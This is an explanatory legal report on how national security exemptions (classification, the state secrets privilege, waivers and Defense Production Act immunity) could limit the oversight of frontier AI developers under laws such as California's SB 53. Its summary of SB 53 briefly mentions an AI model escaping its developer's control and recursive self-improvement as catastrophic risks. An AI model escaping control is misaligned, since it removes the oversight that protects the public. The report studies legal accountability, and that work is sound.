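# National security exemptions and the oversight of AI developers

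## What a national security exemption is and what it can switch off

A national security exemption is a legal rule that releases a person or an activity from a duty, a lawsuit or a disclosure on national security grounds. Such rules exist in many areas of law. For example, a president can use one to excuse a factory from pollution limits, and a government lawyer can use another to keep a document out of court. Legislators and judges created many of these rules long before artificial intelligence (AI) was a concern, but they now affect frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

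Several governments have begun to impose safety duties on AI developers. Governments also want to use the same developers' models for defense and intelligence work, and an official may decide that national security requires a duty to stop applying. Suppose a developer must report a dangerous failure of its model to California, and a federal official announces that nobody outside the federal government may read the report. The effect depends on the legal route the official takes, because each route disables a different part of oversight. Several routes begin with a declaration of strategic necessity, which is a formal finding by the executive that national security requires setting a rule aside. The phrase is a general description, and no single statute uses it.

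### What frontier AI safety laws require

A frontier AI safety regime is a set of laws that make frontier developers assess, disclose, report or limit severe risks from their models. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and the European Union has another in its AI Act. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary codes and finds four obligations in all of them: write a safety framework, assess the model's risks, reduce those risks, and publish the framework, with redactions if necessary. Most of the nine also require incident reports and protect whistleblowers.

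Outside testing is more contentious. Illinois requires it, while California and New York only make developers disclose whether they used it. New York amended its law in March 2026 to bring it close to California's, but IAPP's *The new frontier* lists whistleblower protection and reporting deadlines among the remaining differences.

California's SB 53 places its main duties on developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. This covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and in which a model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control.

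Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The largest developers also send the office a summary of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Developers may not retaliate against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger. Only the state attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation.

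*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarizes recommendations that California published in November 2026. They call for mandatory standards and independent testing throughout training and deployment. They would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor. If the recommendations become law, an exemption could block a shutdown order as well as a reporting duty.

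### The four parts of oversight

In 2007 Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about European public bodies, but the definition also fits a company under a safety law, where it comes down to four parts:

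- a duty;
- information about whether the company has met it;
- someone able to enforce it;
- a remedy, such as a penalty, if the company has not.

Under SB 53, developers' duties include the framework and incident reports. Information goes to the Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general enforces the law through civil penalties. Removing the duties, the flow of information, the enforcer or the penalties can be enough to make the rest ineffective. Bovens argued that transparency alone is not accountability, because no particular body is guaranteed to examine what a company publishes. The possibility of consequences also matters, because without it the company is only volunteering information.

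Two kinds of exemption remove a legal duty. A scope exclusion keeps an activity outside a law, so no official has to grant an exemption. SB 53, for instance, excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. A waiver is an official decision to lift a duty that would otherwise apply. In both cases, a company that doesn't perform the duty breaks no law, so an investigator has no violation to look for.

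Classification legally restricts material to people with a security clearance and a need to know. A state official without a clearance could not lawfully read a classified test result, even if the developer still had a duty to run the test. That would seriously weaken a law like SB 53, because an agency that cannot see the evidence has to take the company's word. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, Singer and others, 2026), describes the law as a bargain in which companies design their own risk management and public bodies get the means to check their claims.

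The state secrets privilege is the US government's right to keep evidence out of a lawsuit because disclosure would harm national security. *The State Secrets Privilege* (Elsea and Liu, 2022) explains that once a court accepts the claim, it cannot order disclosure, however much the other side needs the material. Some cases continue on the remaining evidence and others end. Under a harsher rule, which dates from an 1876 dispute over a Civil War spy's pay, the court must dismiss a suit if its very subject is a state secret. The plaintiff then loses both the evidence and a court that could enforce their claim.

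Immunity prevents an injured person from collecting damages, even when the facts are public and nobody disputes the harm. The Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 statute that lets the president direct private industry for national defense, contains a broad form of immunity. Under section 707, nobody owes damages or penalties for an act or omission that results "directly or indirectly" from compliance with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. American courts also recognize a government contractor defense, which protects suppliers from some lawsuits over products they built to government specifications.

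Secrecy is easier to remedy than the loss of a legal duty. A judge or inspector with a clearance can read a classified file, so oversight can continue. When a duty lapses, there is nothing left to enforce unless the law puts another obligation in its place. Under SB 53, if an exemption keeps the facts from the attorney general, no other plaintiff can seek the penalty.

### Why governments have exemptions

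Executive Order 13526 allows officials to classify information only if they could reasonably expect its unauthorized disclosure to cause "identifiable or describable damage" to national security. The information must also fall within a listed category, such as weapons systems, cryptology, or intelligence sources and methods. An AI incident report could easily qualify. For example, it might show how an intelligence agency learned that a foreign group had stolen a model. If the report were published, the group would learn which source of information to cut off.

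Safety findings can be dangerous. A test showing how to get a model to help with a pathogen is useful to the engineers who must fix the model, but also to anyone who wants the pathogen. California's SB 53 therefore lets developers redact published documents on security grounds and exempts incident reports from the state's public records law.

Both arguments justify keeping a report from the public, and sometimes from most officials, but they do not show that the developer should be excused from writing it. Nor do they justify withholding everything an agency might prefer to keep quiet. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* distinguishes between tests of frontier models, which officials could keep classified, and the capability thresholds that trigger a review, which they could publish. The US government already publishes the technical thresholds it uses in export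 controls on chips.

The need for speed in a crisis is a different kind of reason, and it can justify lifting a duty. During the COVID-19 pandemic, according to LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, federal agencies used the Defense Production Act to make companies produce N95 masks and ventilators on the government's timetable. A company that receives one of these "rated orders" must accept it and put it ahead of other work, which delays its existing customers' orders. Without immunity, those customers might sue, and fear of a lawsuit might make the company hesitate when the government most needed it to act. This reasoning depends on the emergency, so it gives little support to an exemption that continues after the emergency ends.

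### Five questions to ask of an exemption

There are good reasons to have national security exemptions, but not every exemption is a good one. Five questions help distinguish the good from the bad: who decides, what they must find first, who can review the decision, what duties remain, and when the exemption ends.

Two American environmental waivers are quite different examples of national security exemptions. One lifts limits on hazardous air pollutants and is described in EPA's *Clean Air Act Section 112 Presidential Exemption Information*. An email from McLamb (2025), an EPA official, quotes its clause on renewals. The other is the Toxic Substances Control Act's *National defense waiver*, in the U.S. Code.

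| Question | Clean Air Act exemption | Toxic substances waiver |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The president | The president; the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must then grant the waiver |
| On what finding? | The technology to meet the standard is not available, and the exemption is in the national security interest | The waiver is necessary in the interest of national defense |
| Who can review it? | Congress receives a report on each exemption | A judge can read the written reasons in private when they are relevant to a case |
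| What duties remain? | Everything outside section 112 of the Act | Whatever the president leaves in place; a waiver can reach any provision |
| When does it end? | After two years at most, with one or more extensions possible | The provision sets no end date |

The finding a law requires for an exemption often matters more than who makes it. Outsiders can check half of the Clean Air Act test, because engineers can determine whether pollution-control technology is available. They have much less basis for checking whether something is "necessary in the interest of national defense."

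Current federal policy on frontier models has a similar weakness. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government early access to certain models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that the threshold for including a model is classified. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) cites a person familiar with a briefing on the framework, who said officials had not clearly defined "national-security risk".

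The sharpest disagreements are about review. An exemption is self-judging if only the official who invokes it may assess whether its conditions are met. The mining company Freeport-McMoRan came close to reading the Clean Air Act that way when it requested an exemption. It argued that if Congress meant to check the president at all, it meant to do so through its own oversight, using the required reports, rather than through judicial review. Reports to Congress have some value, but legislators may lack the time or votes to act on them. The Supreme Court was warier of executive claims in its 1953 decision on state secrets, which Elsea and Liu quote: "a complete abandonment of judicial control would lead to intolerable abuses." The Court also warned that too much judicial inquiry could expose the secret itself.

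The toxic substances waiver suggests one way to oversee an exemption that involves secrets. The agency must record its reasons in writing, and a judge can read them privately. If even the notice of a waiver would harm national defense, the agency can withhold it from the public but must notify the Armed Services Committees of both houses of Congress. The judge and the committees are examples of cleared overseers, meaning judges, inspectors, legislators or examiners who may see classified material and are independent of the body they oversee.

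A more demanding question than which duties remain is whether the law replaces a duty lifted by an exemption with a substitute duty, an equivalent obligation usually owed to an overseer with a security clearance. For example, a developer excused from publishing a risk assessment might still have to give it to a cleared inspector.

An end date doesn't guarantee that an exemption will end. A two-year limit requires a president to decide again whether to continue it, which is better than letting it continue automatically. But the Clean Air Act permits repeated extensions, and an emergency measure can become permanent through renewals that few people notice.

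### Exemptions companies seek and exemptions governments impose

Companies request some exemptions themselves. In 2025 the EPA set up an email address for exemption requests under the Clean Air Act and gave companies until March 31 to apply. Freeport-McMoRan sought an exemption for its copper smelter in Miami, Arizona. Such a company has a commercial reason to want an exemption even if its security argument is weak, so the evidence behind the national security finding needs close attention.

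Governments impose other exemptions, sometimes to the company's disadvantage. Only the government can claim or waive the state secrets privilege. In a 2011 Supreme Court case that Elsea and Liu describe, a defense contractor had a plausible answer to the government's charge that it had broken a contract, but could not litigate it because doing so would have exposed stealth technology. An AI developer could likewise be barred from using the documents that would clear it of a safety failure.

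National security law can also coerce a developer without exempting it from anything. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its newest systems. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and the company suspended access for all customers to comply, RUSI reports. The DPA, which the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic in 2026, can both coerce a company and shield it, because the company must obey the order and section 707 protects it from claims over what it did to comply.

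RUSI notes that early-access status with the US government can help a developer win contracts, while a company that officials have just labeled a supply-chain risk has little leverage to refuse a "voluntary" request.

A developer that objects to an order may challenge it in court, and the lawsuit can make facts public. Oversight is harder when the government wants secrecy and the developer wants protection from liability. Neither then has much reason to challenge the exemption, and people may never learn of the risk they are exposed to.

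## How the state secrets privilege ends lawsuits against companies

The state secrets privilege belongs to the US government, but it has also protected companies that built weapons, planned secret flights or did other classified work. A successful claim of privilege can keep a court from ever deciding whether a company's conduct was lawful.

Judges developed the privilege over many cases, but most of its rules come from two Supreme Court decisions. *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) lets the government withhold particular pieces of evidence. *Totten v. United States* (1876), a case about a Civil War spy's pay, bars a lawsuit if its very subject is secret.

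### From a formal claim to dismissal

Under *Reynolds*, the head of the department that controls the information must personally consider the matter and claim the privilege in writing. A company cannot claim the privilege itself, although Elsea and Liu note that contractors seem to have tried. In a lawsuit between private parties, the government has to join the case to protect its secrets. It can do so at any stage, even before the defendant answers the complaint.

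The judge then decides whether there is a "reasonable danger" that disclosure would expose military matters that should stay secret for national security. The government has to persuade the judge, but the judge may never read the documents. How closely judges look depends largely on how much the other side needs the evidence. A judge may privately read a file if the plaintiff's whole case rests on it, but may accept an official's written statement instead if the plaintiff can prove the same point another way.

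Courts often try to separate secret material from the rest, for example by blacking out parts of a document. The government can object that harmless-looking facts reveal a secret when pieced together, an argument known as the mosaic theory. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, accepted this argument in a dispute over waste at Area 51, a secret base. The theory makes separation much harder, because almost any fact about a secret program might help reveal a secret.

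Once a judge has upheld the privilege claim, plaintiffs often cannot prove their case with the remaining evidence. In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), people the CIA had targeted sued over the alleged interception of their messages. They had some public evidence of the targeting but none that could establish unlawful surveillance, so the court dismissed the suit.

A court may also dismiss a case because the privilege prevents the defendant from presenting a valid defense. In *Molerio v. FBI* (1984), a job applicant accused the bureau of rejecting him over his father's politics. The FBI said its reason was lawful but secret. The judges examined the reason in private, agreed with the bureau, and ended the case because the FBI could not present its defense in open court. An AI developer could benefit from the same rule if classified records showed that someone else had caused the accident it was being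 sued over.

The most drastic ground for dismissal is that secrets are so central to the dispute that any trial would risk exposing them. In 2005 an appeals court dismissed a covert CIA officer's race discrimination suit on this ground, because a trial would have had to examine how the agency ran its operations. A judge who dismisses a case this way does not have to decide who would have won.

### The accident report in Reynolds

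In October 1948 an Air Force B-29 crashed in Georgia while testing secret electronic equipment. Three of the dead were civilians. Their widows sued the government and asked for the official accident report and the surviving crew's statements. The Air Force refused to hand these over, even to the trial judge, so the judge ruled that the government had been negligent. An appeals court upheld the ruling.

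The Supreme Court reversed the decision without reading the report. The Air Force had offered to let the widows question the survivors, so the Court concluded that the widows had another way to learn what happened and did not need the documents badly enough. They later settled for $170,000, less than the trial court had awarded them.

About half a century later, the daughter of one of the dead men found the declassified report on the internet. Investigators had traced the crash to an engine fire and found that the Air Force had not made changes its own technical orders required to reduce the risk of fire. The families said the report contained nothing about the secret equipment. They asked the Supreme Court to reopen the case, arguing that the government had deceived the Court.

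The Court refused in 2003, and the families went back to the lower courts. As Elsea and Liu recount, a district judge thought the report might have revealed developments in Air Force engineering even if it did not describe the equipment. The appeals court agreed in 2005 that there had been no fraud, because there was an "obviously reasonable truthful interpretation" of what the Air Force had told the courts. The Supreme Court again declined to hear the case.

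The leading case on the privilege concerned a document that would have helped the families prove negligence. They never proved that the Air Force had lied, but nobody outside the government checked the document before the Court ruled. A report on the failure of a military AI system could easily contain the same mixture of sensitive engineering details and evidence of ordinary carelessness. A judge who relies on an official's description of such a report cannot tell how much of each it contains.

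### Lawsuits whose subject is secret

The spy's estate in *Totten* sued under a contract that it said President Lincoln had signed. The Supreme Court reasoned that both sides had agreed to keep the arrangement secret and that a lawsuit would break that agreement, so no court could hear the claim. In 2005, the Court applied the same rule to two people who said they had spied for the CIA during the Cold War.

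The Supreme Court applied the rule to the defense industry in *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011). The Navy had hired General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas to develop a stealth aircraft, the A-12. When the companies fell behind schedule, the Navy canceled the contract and demanded the return of about $1.35 billion in payments. The companies argued that the government had caused the delay by failing to share what it already knew about stealth technology.

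The Supreme Court decided it would be unrealistic to hear the government's claim when secrecy prevented the companies from presenting their defense, so it refused to help either side. The companies could keep the payments but could not recover the additional money they said the Navy owed them. The Court reasoned that both parties must have accepted this risk when they signed the contract.

An AI developer that sells to a classified program takes on a similar risk and may be unable to recover its money in court if the government refuses to pay. The Court expected contractors to plan for this risk in later agreements. An article in the *Journal of Business & Technology Law*, also titled *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States*, argues that the government is unlikely to cooperate because officials can now use the rule to their advantage and have little incentive to negotiate a way around it.

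### Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan

The boundary between the two rules was central to *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2010. Five men said the CIA had seized them and secretly flown them to places where interrogators tortured them. They sued Jeppesen, a Boeing subsidiary, accusing it of planning the flights. The government joined the case, claimed the privilege and asked for dismissal.

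The court dismissed the suit by six votes to five. The majority applied the *Reynolds* rule about evidence and did not rely on *Totten*. It was willing to assume that the men could make out a case from public sources, but concluded that Jeppesen could not defend itself without a serious risk of revealing how the CIA ran the program and who had helped. The dissenting judges would have made the company answer the complaint and then considered the privilege one piece of evidence at a time.

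A company that had never promised the plaintiffs secrecy therefore avoided trial, although the plaintiffs had public evidence against it. *Transformation of the State Secrets Doctrine* (2012) criticizes this result, along with a 2007 decision against Khaled El-Masri, a German citizen who sued over his detention by the CIA. According to the article, both courts protected facts when they should have protected only evidence. This prevented plaintiffs from proving a fact even with sources the privilege didn't cover, which turned a rule about evidence into something close to the *Totten* bar. *The State Secrets Sidestep*, a Cato Institute article, finds that the executive branch has worked, with some success, to blur the two rules.

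Courts do not always go as far as the Ninth Circuit did. In 2006 a federal judge refused to dismiss a wiretapping suit against AT&T, and two years later Congress passed a law protecting telephone companies from such suits.

### Two Supreme Court decisions in 2022

In *United States v. Zubaydah*, Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner at Guantanamo Bay, sought testimony from two former CIA contractors who had helped devise the agency's interrogation program. He wanted them to give Polish prosecutors evidence about his treatment at a secret CIA prison. The European Court of Human Rights had already found that the prison was in Poland, and a former Polish president had acknowledged it, but the US government had never confirmed it.

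Six justices voted to dismiss the request. The majority held that confirmation by an insider differs from press speculation because it leaves almost no doubt. The contractors had been so central to the program that their answers would be "tantamount to a disclosure from the CIA itself." Justice Kagan would have let Zubaydah reword his questions to avoid mentioning Poland. Justices Gorsuch and Sotomayor thought no secret was left to protect and the government was mainly avoiding embarrassment.

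Engineers who install an AI model for an intelligence agency could be in the same position as the contractors. Even if newspapers had described the project in detail, the government could argue that the engineers' testimony would confirm the reports. But the Court kept its decision narrow and left open whether a different request might succeed. The same two contractors had testified in an earlier case without objection from the government.

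In *FBI v. Fazaga*, the plaintiffs accused the FBI of illegal surveillance, and the courts considered whether Congress had replaced the privilege in such cases. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), judges review secret surveillance files in private when deciding whether surveillance was lawful. The Ninth Circuit held that judges should follow this procedure instead of applying the privilege. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, partly because the statute does not mention the privilege.

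Elsea and Liu expect the same reasoning to apply to other laws that let judges see classified material, such as a 2018 law under which officials can bar a technology supplier from federal systems. A safety law that only let a judge review such material privately might therefore leave the privilege intact. Congress can override a rule made by judges if it addresses the point directly, although several courts have suggested that this privilege also comes partly from the president's constitutional powers. In *Chamber of Secrets*, Murphy (2025) urges Congress to pass the State Secrets Protection Act, an earlier bill that would strengthen judges' control over claims of privilege.

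Companies that challenge government decisions face further uncertainty. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to remove software made by the cybersecurity company Kaspersky Lab. The department said it had relied on public information but also held classified information that supported the order. A court dismissed Kaspersky's challenge on grounds unrelated to the state secrets privilege. According to Elsea and Liu, if the government had claimed the privilege, the court might have sent the order back to the department because it could not assess an incomplete record, or it might have dismissed the suit because the department could not defend itself.

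### How often the government uses the privilege

Estimates of how often the government uses the privilege vary widely because researchers count different things. In *Update on State Secrets Litigation Under the Trump Administration*, the law firm Wiley puts the number of published civil cases since 1953 at fewer than 100 and says the government uses the privilege sparingly. Laura Donohue of Georgetown University counted more than 100 assertions between 2001 and 2009 alone, according to FAS's *Law Review Papers on the State Secrets Privilege*. In scores of other cases, litigants raised the doctrine themselves because they expected the government to step in.

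Donohue's larger number is probably closer to actual practice. *The Shadow of State Secrets*, the article in which she reported it, points out that published opinions leave out sealed rulings and the unpublished decisions that make up about 80 percent of the appeals courts' work. They also leave out plaintiffs who give up when the government threatens to claim the privilege.

In 2007, the law professor Robert Chesney surveyed published decisions and did not find that the George W. Bush administration was using the privilege more often than its predecessors or in new kinds of cases. Cassman later assembled more than 300 cases for *Keep It Secret, Keep It Safe* and found that assertions had become much more frequent after September 11, 2001. In cases involving the government, however, courts accepted them at roughly the same rate as before. Cassman saw no obvious abuse in the data but was troubled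 by how often courts upheld the privilege.

None of these totals measures how often a company avoided liability, but there is plenty of evidence that companies are involved. Donohue's *The shadow of state secrets* devotes its first part to government contractors, with separate headings for patent disputes, product liability and wrongful death. FAS's *Private Lawsuit Jeopardizes State Secrets, US Says* notes that the Justice Department reviewed its pending cases in 2011 and reported that several were purely private disputes. Cassman found that since 2001 courts have mostly avoided ruling on the privilege in lawsuits between private parties.

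Outright dismissal is less common than the best-known cases suggest. *Brief of Professor Laura K. Donohue as Amicus Curiae*, filed in *Fazaga*, traces the privilege to English trials of the early nineteenth century. In one, a plaintiff could not use a colonial governor's written instructions as evidence but won anyway by proving the governor's role in other ways. The brief finds that between *Reynolds* and 1978, American courts dismissed no cases because of the privilege, except those involving secret contracts. Since then, most dismissals have occurred because the plaintiff could not prove a basic case without the excluded evidence. Only a few courts have dismissed suits without appearing to examine their merits.

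That history weakens the claim that the privilege works as automatic immunity, but an injured person whose case it ends still loses. After Iraqi missiles struck the USS *Stark* in 1987, the estate of a dead sailor sued General Dynamics and other manufacturers over the ship's defensive weapons. The estate needed secret information about how the weapons worked and when the crew could use them. Without that information, it could not make its case, and the manufacturers did not have to show that their products were safe.

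A plaintiff with enough evidence that the privilege doesn't cover can still win. Three Iraqi men sued CACI, a company that had supplied interrogators to the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. The government successfully claimed the privilege over some of the evidence, but the case went to trial. In 2024 a jury awarded the men $42 million, and CACI appealed.

### The Justice Department's limits and recent claims

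In September 2009 Attorney General Eric Holder introduced an internal policy that has a review committee examine proposed claims of privilege. Holder said the government should use the privilege "only when necessary and in the narrowest way possible." The policy also forbids officials to claim the privilege to conceal lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment.

The policy had little visible effect at first. *New State Secrets Policy Yields Familiar Result* (Aftergood, 2009) describes an early test, a surveillance case called *Shubert*. The department looked for a way to let the lawsuit continue without the classified information, but decided to seek dismissal of the whole case. Officials who break the policy answer to other officials. The policy also does not oblige the government to cooperate with a court after claiming the privilege, which the legal scholar Christina Wells identified as a basic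 weakness.

Judges have occasionally been stricter than the department. FAS's *Court Denies Motion to Dismiss State Secrets Case* reports that a court refused to dismiss a lawsuit over the government's "no fly" list even though Holder had formally claimed the privilege.

The government has continued to intervene in private disputes. In *Restis v. UANI* (2015), it sought to end a Greek shipping magnate's defamation suit against an American advocacy group, and the judge dismissed the case. Crowell & Moring's *Government Assertion of State Secrets Privilege in Private Party Litigation* (2017) describes a similar intervention in a $69 million lawsuit against a subsidiary of the engineering company AECOM. The government had not been a party to that suit either, but it argued that the court had to dismiss the case to protect classified information.

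Fortune (2025) reports that the Trump administration used the privilege in March 2025 to withhold details of flights that had taken Venezuelan migrants to El Salvador. Judge James Boasberg was trying to establish whether officials had defied his order to turn the planes around. The claims appear to have covered the timing of the flights and the arrangement with El Salvador. Just Security objected that the privilege protects only actual secrets, and that this information did not qualify. Any safety law runs a similar risk, because officials may claim the privilege when a court is examining their own compliance.

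A patent and copyright dispute over software for identifying objects is closer to AI. Law360's *Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege* reports that the software's owner accused the government of infringement, and the government defeated the lawsuit by invoking the state secrets privilege. The case concerned ownership, not safety, but it suggests that a software company's own claims may fail when they touch on classified work.

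### A lawsuit over a classified AI system

In a hypothetical case, the Air Force adapts a commercial AI model to steer drones in a classified program. A drone leaves its test range and hits a car, and the injured driver sues the model's developer. She can prove the crash and her injuries. She can also use the developer's published documents and outside researchers' tests of the commercial model. The Air Force holds the flight logs, the accident report and the record of its changes to the model.

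The secretary of the Air Force would have to claim the privilege. The driver would argue that she has no other way to find out why the drone left its course. That is a strong reason for the judge to read the logs in private, and if nobody else can explain what the model did, it is stronger than the one the widows had in *Reynolds*. If the judge upholds the privilege, the driver's chances will depend on what she is trying to prove.

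| Claim against the developer | Evidence that remains | Evidence the privilege removes | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The version made for the Air Force was defective | The crash site and the driver's injuries | The changes to the model, the logs and the accident report | Dismissal for lack of proof |
| The commercial model had the same defect | Public documents and outside tests | Logs linking the defect to this crash | Possible survival, if wreckage or witnesses can show the cause |
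| The developer never published the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires | The company's website and its unclassified records | Probably nothing important | Survival, but only the state attorney general can sue |

The second claim is the driver's best hope of compensation, but the developer might argue that the Air Force had switched off a safeguard that would have stopped the drone. If secret logs confirm this, a court could dismiss the case, as in *Molerio*. The judge should read the logs before dismissing it, because a developer could otherwise escape liability with a defense that the logs would disprove.

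A court that followed *Jeppesen* might go further and dismiss the claim because any trial would reveal too much about the drone program. The developer would then avoid liability even if its model had caused the crash. Suing the Air Force instead would probably not help the driver, because the government could invoke the same privilege it used against the widows.

Her strongest evidence would be whatever the developer had recorded before the model entered the classified program. If a safety law had required the company to test the commercial model for this kind of failure and publish the results, she could use those results without asking the Air Force for anything. They might not prove what happened on the day of the crash, but they could show that the developer knew about the defect and sold the model anyway.

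## Orders and immunity under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA) changes what a company owes to other people, whereas the state secrets privilege shields a company by keeping evidence out of court. Congress passed the Act in the first months of the Korean War so that the military could get goods ahead of civilian buyers. Its definition of national defense now also covers energy, space, homeland security and critical infrastructure.

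| Provision | What it requires | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Priority for government orders (section 101) | A presidential judgment that priority is necessary or appropriate for national defense | An existing product or service, ahead of other customers |
| Compelled contracts and allocation (section 101) | The same judgment; controlling a material's general distribution to civilians also takes a finding that it is scarce and essential, and that defense needs would otherwise cause serious shortages | A contract the company did not want, or government control over who gets the goods |
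| Information gathering (section 705) | A need for the information to administer or enforce the Act | Reports and records, mostly confidential |
| Immunity (section 707) | A rule, regulation or order under the Act, and conduct that results from complying with it | Protection from damages and penalties |
| Voluntary agreements (section 708) | A presidential finding of a possible direct threat to national defense or its preparedness programs | Cooperation between companies, with a defense against antitrust claims |

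### What the government can demand

Priority orders are routine. A federal report cited in *Defending the Producers* (Class and Greenspoon, 2020) put the Defense Department's total at about 300,000 a year. Such an order would require an AI developer to serve the government before other customers when supplying a model it already sells. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, considers this power well established, including for software. Commerce Department rules let a company reject a priority order if it does not supply the item or if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, but the Commerce Department can override either ground.

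The power to compel contracts and allocate goods is much broader. The president can make any capable company accept a contract, and can distribute materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions seem necessary or appropriate. During the Korean War, officials used this power to ration aluminum and copper. According to James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, governments have barely used the allocation power since then, except for medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. In principle, a president could use it to divide scarce computing capacity between AI developers and the military.

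Section 705 only lets the government collect information. The Obama administration used the Act to make telecommunications companies disclose which foreign-made parts they had installed. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that most of what officials collect this way must stay confidential. The maximum fine is $10,000 for either refusing to provide information or breaching confidentiality. Federal officials might therefore learn a great deal about a model from a section 705 report, while state regulators and the public learn nothing from it.

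With the president's approval, frontier developers could use a voluntary agreement under section 708 to share security findings, or to set tests that each would run before a release, without a court treating their cooperation as a cartel. Under the same section, in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, no other provision of the Act gives anyone immunity from the antitrust laws. Two developers that divided up customers while filling rated orders therefore could not rely on section 707 if a rival sued them for it.

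### What section 707 requires

Section 707 protects a company from "damages or penalties" only for conduct that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with a rule, regulation or order under the Act. To claim this protection, a company has to identify the rule, regulation or order and connect its compliance to the conduct that prompted the lawsuit. The connection can be indirect, but if the company would have done the same thing without the order, its conduct did not result from compliance.

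The text does not mention injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something, so a judge who could not make a company pay might still be able to order it to change its behavior.

Courts have rarely had to interpret section 707. In 1984 a federal judge found only two cases on it in more than three decades, both about broken contracts. In one, *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), the airline sued over late deliveries of passenger jets, and the manufacturer replied that the government had made it fill military orders for the Vietnam War first. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted the defense and applied section 707 even to informal pressure, as long as the pressure was part of a "concerted government priorities policy."

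That part of the decision could help AI developers. A company that had received only phone calls from the Pentagon might claim that it had complied with a government policy, even without a written order for a court to examine. But the Fifth Circuit also said that section 707 restates an old contract rule, which excuses a party when performance becomes impossible. If that is all the section does, it offers no defense against an injured person who had no contract with the company.

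### Broken contracts and injured people

The main unsettled question about section 707 is whether it protects companies from claims by injured people. In the 1984 decision approving a settlement between veterans and the makers of the defoliant Agent Orange, the judge suggested that it probably does not. He reasoned that the immunity should match the risks that a priority order creates. He also doubted that Congress would have changed the law on injuries without saying so, since an earlier wartime statute had explicitly provided for payments to contractors.

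That opinion could still help a developer, because the judge listed an increased danger to employees or users from "speeded-up production" among the risks of a priority order. He thought this danger was unlikely to matter much in practice and that the government contractor defense already dealt with it. But it would be the main issue if the government wanted an AI model before its tests were finished.

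In *Hercules, Inc. v. United States* (1996), two manufacturers wanted the government to repay what Agent Orange claims had cost them. One of them, the Wm. T. Thompson Company, had made the chemical under a DPA order and the threat of fines. The Supreme Court ruled against them because section 707 gives companies a defense to liability but does not promise to reimburse them if they pay anyway. The U.S. Department of Justice had also argued for a narrower reading, under which the section protects contractors only from claims by customers whose orders the government displaced, but the Court declined to decide that point.

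Lawyers have since disagreed about whether the section protects companies from claims by injured third parties. Reed Smith's *Summary of Selected Provisions of DPA* (2020), a law firm's guide from the start of the pandemic, advised that it gives no blanket protection. Class and Greenspoon, lawyers who defend manufacturers, argue that it should protect companies and point out that the text contains no exception for injuries. They also think the 1984 judge underestimated the danger of compelled production, because a carmaker forced to build ventilators is more likely to make a mistake than a company making its usual product.

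The word "penalties" in section 707 supports reading the immunity to cover more than contract claims, because penalties usually come from a government, while a disappointed customer normally sues for damages. A developer may therefore find it easier to use section 707 against a state attorney general than against an injured person. A judge could reasonably think it unfair to fine a company for obeying a federal order but still hesitate to leave an accident victim without compensation.

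### Meatpackers and weedkiller

An order under the Act can be hard to identify, as it was in the meatpacking industry. In an executive order on April 28, 2020, President Trump delegated the Act's priority and allocation powers over meat and poultry to the secretary of agriculture and directed him to keep processors operating, consistent with federal health guidance. Families of workers who had died of COVID-19 sued Tyson Foods over conditions at its plant in Waterloo, Iowa, and Tyson tried to move the cases to federal court, arguing that it had been acting under federal direction.

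In *Buljic v. Tyson Foods* (2021), the Eighth Circuit rejected that argument, and the Fifth Circuit did the same a year later in *Glenn v. Tyson Foods*, a case involving workers in Texas. These decisions determined which courts would hear the lawsuits, so they did not settle what section 707 means. They do suggest that general encouragement to stay open does not amount to a federal command. Tyson's argument was also weaker in the Iowa case because the workers had caught the virus before Trump signed the order. And since the order directed the secretary to follow health guidance, a company that ignored the guidance would struggle to blame the order for the result.

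Executive Order 14387, which Trump signed on February 18, 2026, refers directly to section 707. The order, *Promoting the National Defense by Ensuring an Adequate Supply of Elemental Phosphorus* (Federal Register, 2026), covers phosphorus and glyphosate-based weedkillers. The military uses phosphorus in smoke and incendiary devices, and manufacturers need it for semiconductors and glyphosate. The United States has one producer of the two materials and imports more than six million kilograms of elemental phosphorus a year.

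The order finds that both materials meet the Act's test for controlling civilian distribution. It gives the priority and allocation powers to the secretary of agriculture and "confers all immunity provided for in section 707." Bayer, which owns the Roundup brand, has faced many lawsuits from people who say glyphosate gave them cancer, so immunity could be very valuable to it.

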